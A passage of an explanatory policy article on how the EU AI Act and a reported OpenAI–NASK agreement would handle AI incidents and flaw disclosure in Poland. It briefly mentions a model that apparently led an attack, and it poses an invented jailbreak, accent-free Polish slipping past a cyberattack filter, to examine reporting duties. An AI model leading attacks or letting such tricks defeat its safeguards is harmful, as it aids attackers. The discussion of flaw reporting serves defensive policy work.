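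EU rules don't require an independent investigation of such an incident, nor do they require the developer to routinely share its lessons with other companies. GovAI recommends adding both requirements and extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has made a similar, voluntary proposal for incidents during testing. The Act is weakest on those incidents because its duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market. It is doubtful how far they apply to a model like the one that led the attack, which OpenAI never meant to release.

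### Poland's supervisor and NASK

Member states supervise most other uses of AI, and each must name an authority to do this. Poland needs a national law to do so. The digital affairs ministry published a first draft in October 2024, and its drafts would create the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence to inspect companies and impose fines. The law's present status is uncertain, and a final version may differ from the drafts. According to Gao, only eight of the 27 member states had told the EU who their single point of contact was by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

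The delay matters less for an agreement about frontier models, because the AI Office, not a Polish authority, supervises OpenAI as the maker of a general-purpose model. A Polish supervisor would be more concerned with, for example, a bank in Poznań that used AI to decide who gets a loan, and the rules for that don't apply until December 2027.

NASK appears to have no formal role in enforcing the Act. The OECD's entry on NASK's centre mentions no power to inspect or fine. The digital affairs minister, who supervises NASK, could give it a role by making it the new commission's technical laboratory. The commission would need one, since few Polish public bodies can test a language model. NASK would then have to explain how it could examine OpenAI's products for a regulator while partnering with OpenAI.

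### If NASK found a serious flaw

Suppose NASK discovers that people who type in Polish without accents can usually get past the filter that stops an OpenAI model from helping with cyberattacks, and that the model is already on sale in Poland. This example is invented, but NASK has tested filters on this kind of text.

NASK would tell OpenAI, since only OpenAI can repair the filter. Without the text of the agreement, outsiders can't know whether it requires this, or whether NASK could also warn its minister, the AI Office or other developers. The same trick could work on other developers' models, so they may need the warning too. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, complain that researchers often report a flaw to one company and ignore others that it affects. They propose a coordination centre to pass such reports on. CERT Polska already does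 similar work for ordinary software.

OpenAI might not have to tell any authority about a flaw that no attacker has used. The Act requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines by their results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so such a flaw probably doesn't qualify. OpenAI would still have to reduce the risk, but it could do so without disclosing the flaw.

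Nobody could order OpenAI to fix a flaw under the agreement, unless the unpublished text is more binding than the word "explore" suggests. OpenAI would probably act anyway, as it did within one business day when US testers reported flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

Whether NASK could publish its findings is unknown. If its researchers found the flaw as ordinary customers, the agreement might not cover it. Companies that follow the EU code of practice promise selected outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models. They also promise not to retaliate over published findings, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. OpenAI has endorsed the code, so NASK could reasonably ask for the same limit on delays in its own agreement.

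The AI Office could also investigate the same flaw. NASK could prompt an investigation by submitting a complaint, as anyone may do if they suspect a breach of the rules the Office enforces.

| Question | OpenAI–NASK agreement | AI Office evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access? | OpenAI; the terms are unknown | The Commission, which can fine OpenAI for refusing |
| Who must be told? | Presumably OpenAI; any deadline or other recipients are unknown | Experts report to the Office, which takes the matter up with OpenAI |
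| Who can order a fix? | Apparently nobody | The Commission |
| Who may publish? | OpenAI; NASK's rights are unknown | The Commission, within the Act's confidentiality rules |

The AI Act's confidentiality rules also bind outside experts, and the Commission has no general duty to publish an evaluation. A NASK researcher who worked for the AI Office might therefore have much more access to the model than a customer does, but face much tighter limits on discussing it.

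The legal route is also slower. The Office has to consult the member states before it evaluates a model, give reasons for its request and allow OpenAI time to respond, and attackers could be using the trick meanwhile. NASK would do best to go to OpenAI first, and to the AI Office if the company refused or stalled. This works only if the agreement leaves NASK free to approach the Office, and whether it does is one of the most important things to learn from the text. No contract with NASK can limit the Commission's powers over OpenAI.

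If the flaw were in an unreleased model, the US government might also have a say. Ten days before the Polish agreement, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had not published its new framework for frontier models, and that outsiders did not know whether it barred companies from sharing them with foreign governments. NASK is a state institute, so such a ban could cover it even if OpenAI were willing to give it early access.
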